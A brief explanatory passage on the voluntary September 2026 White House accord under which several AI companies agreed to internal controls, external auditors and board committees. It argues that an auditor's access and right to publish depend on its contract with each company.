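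Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor's rights to see evidence and publish findings therefore have to come from its agreement with the company. A company can look for a lenient auditor or give a strict one the access that METR has.
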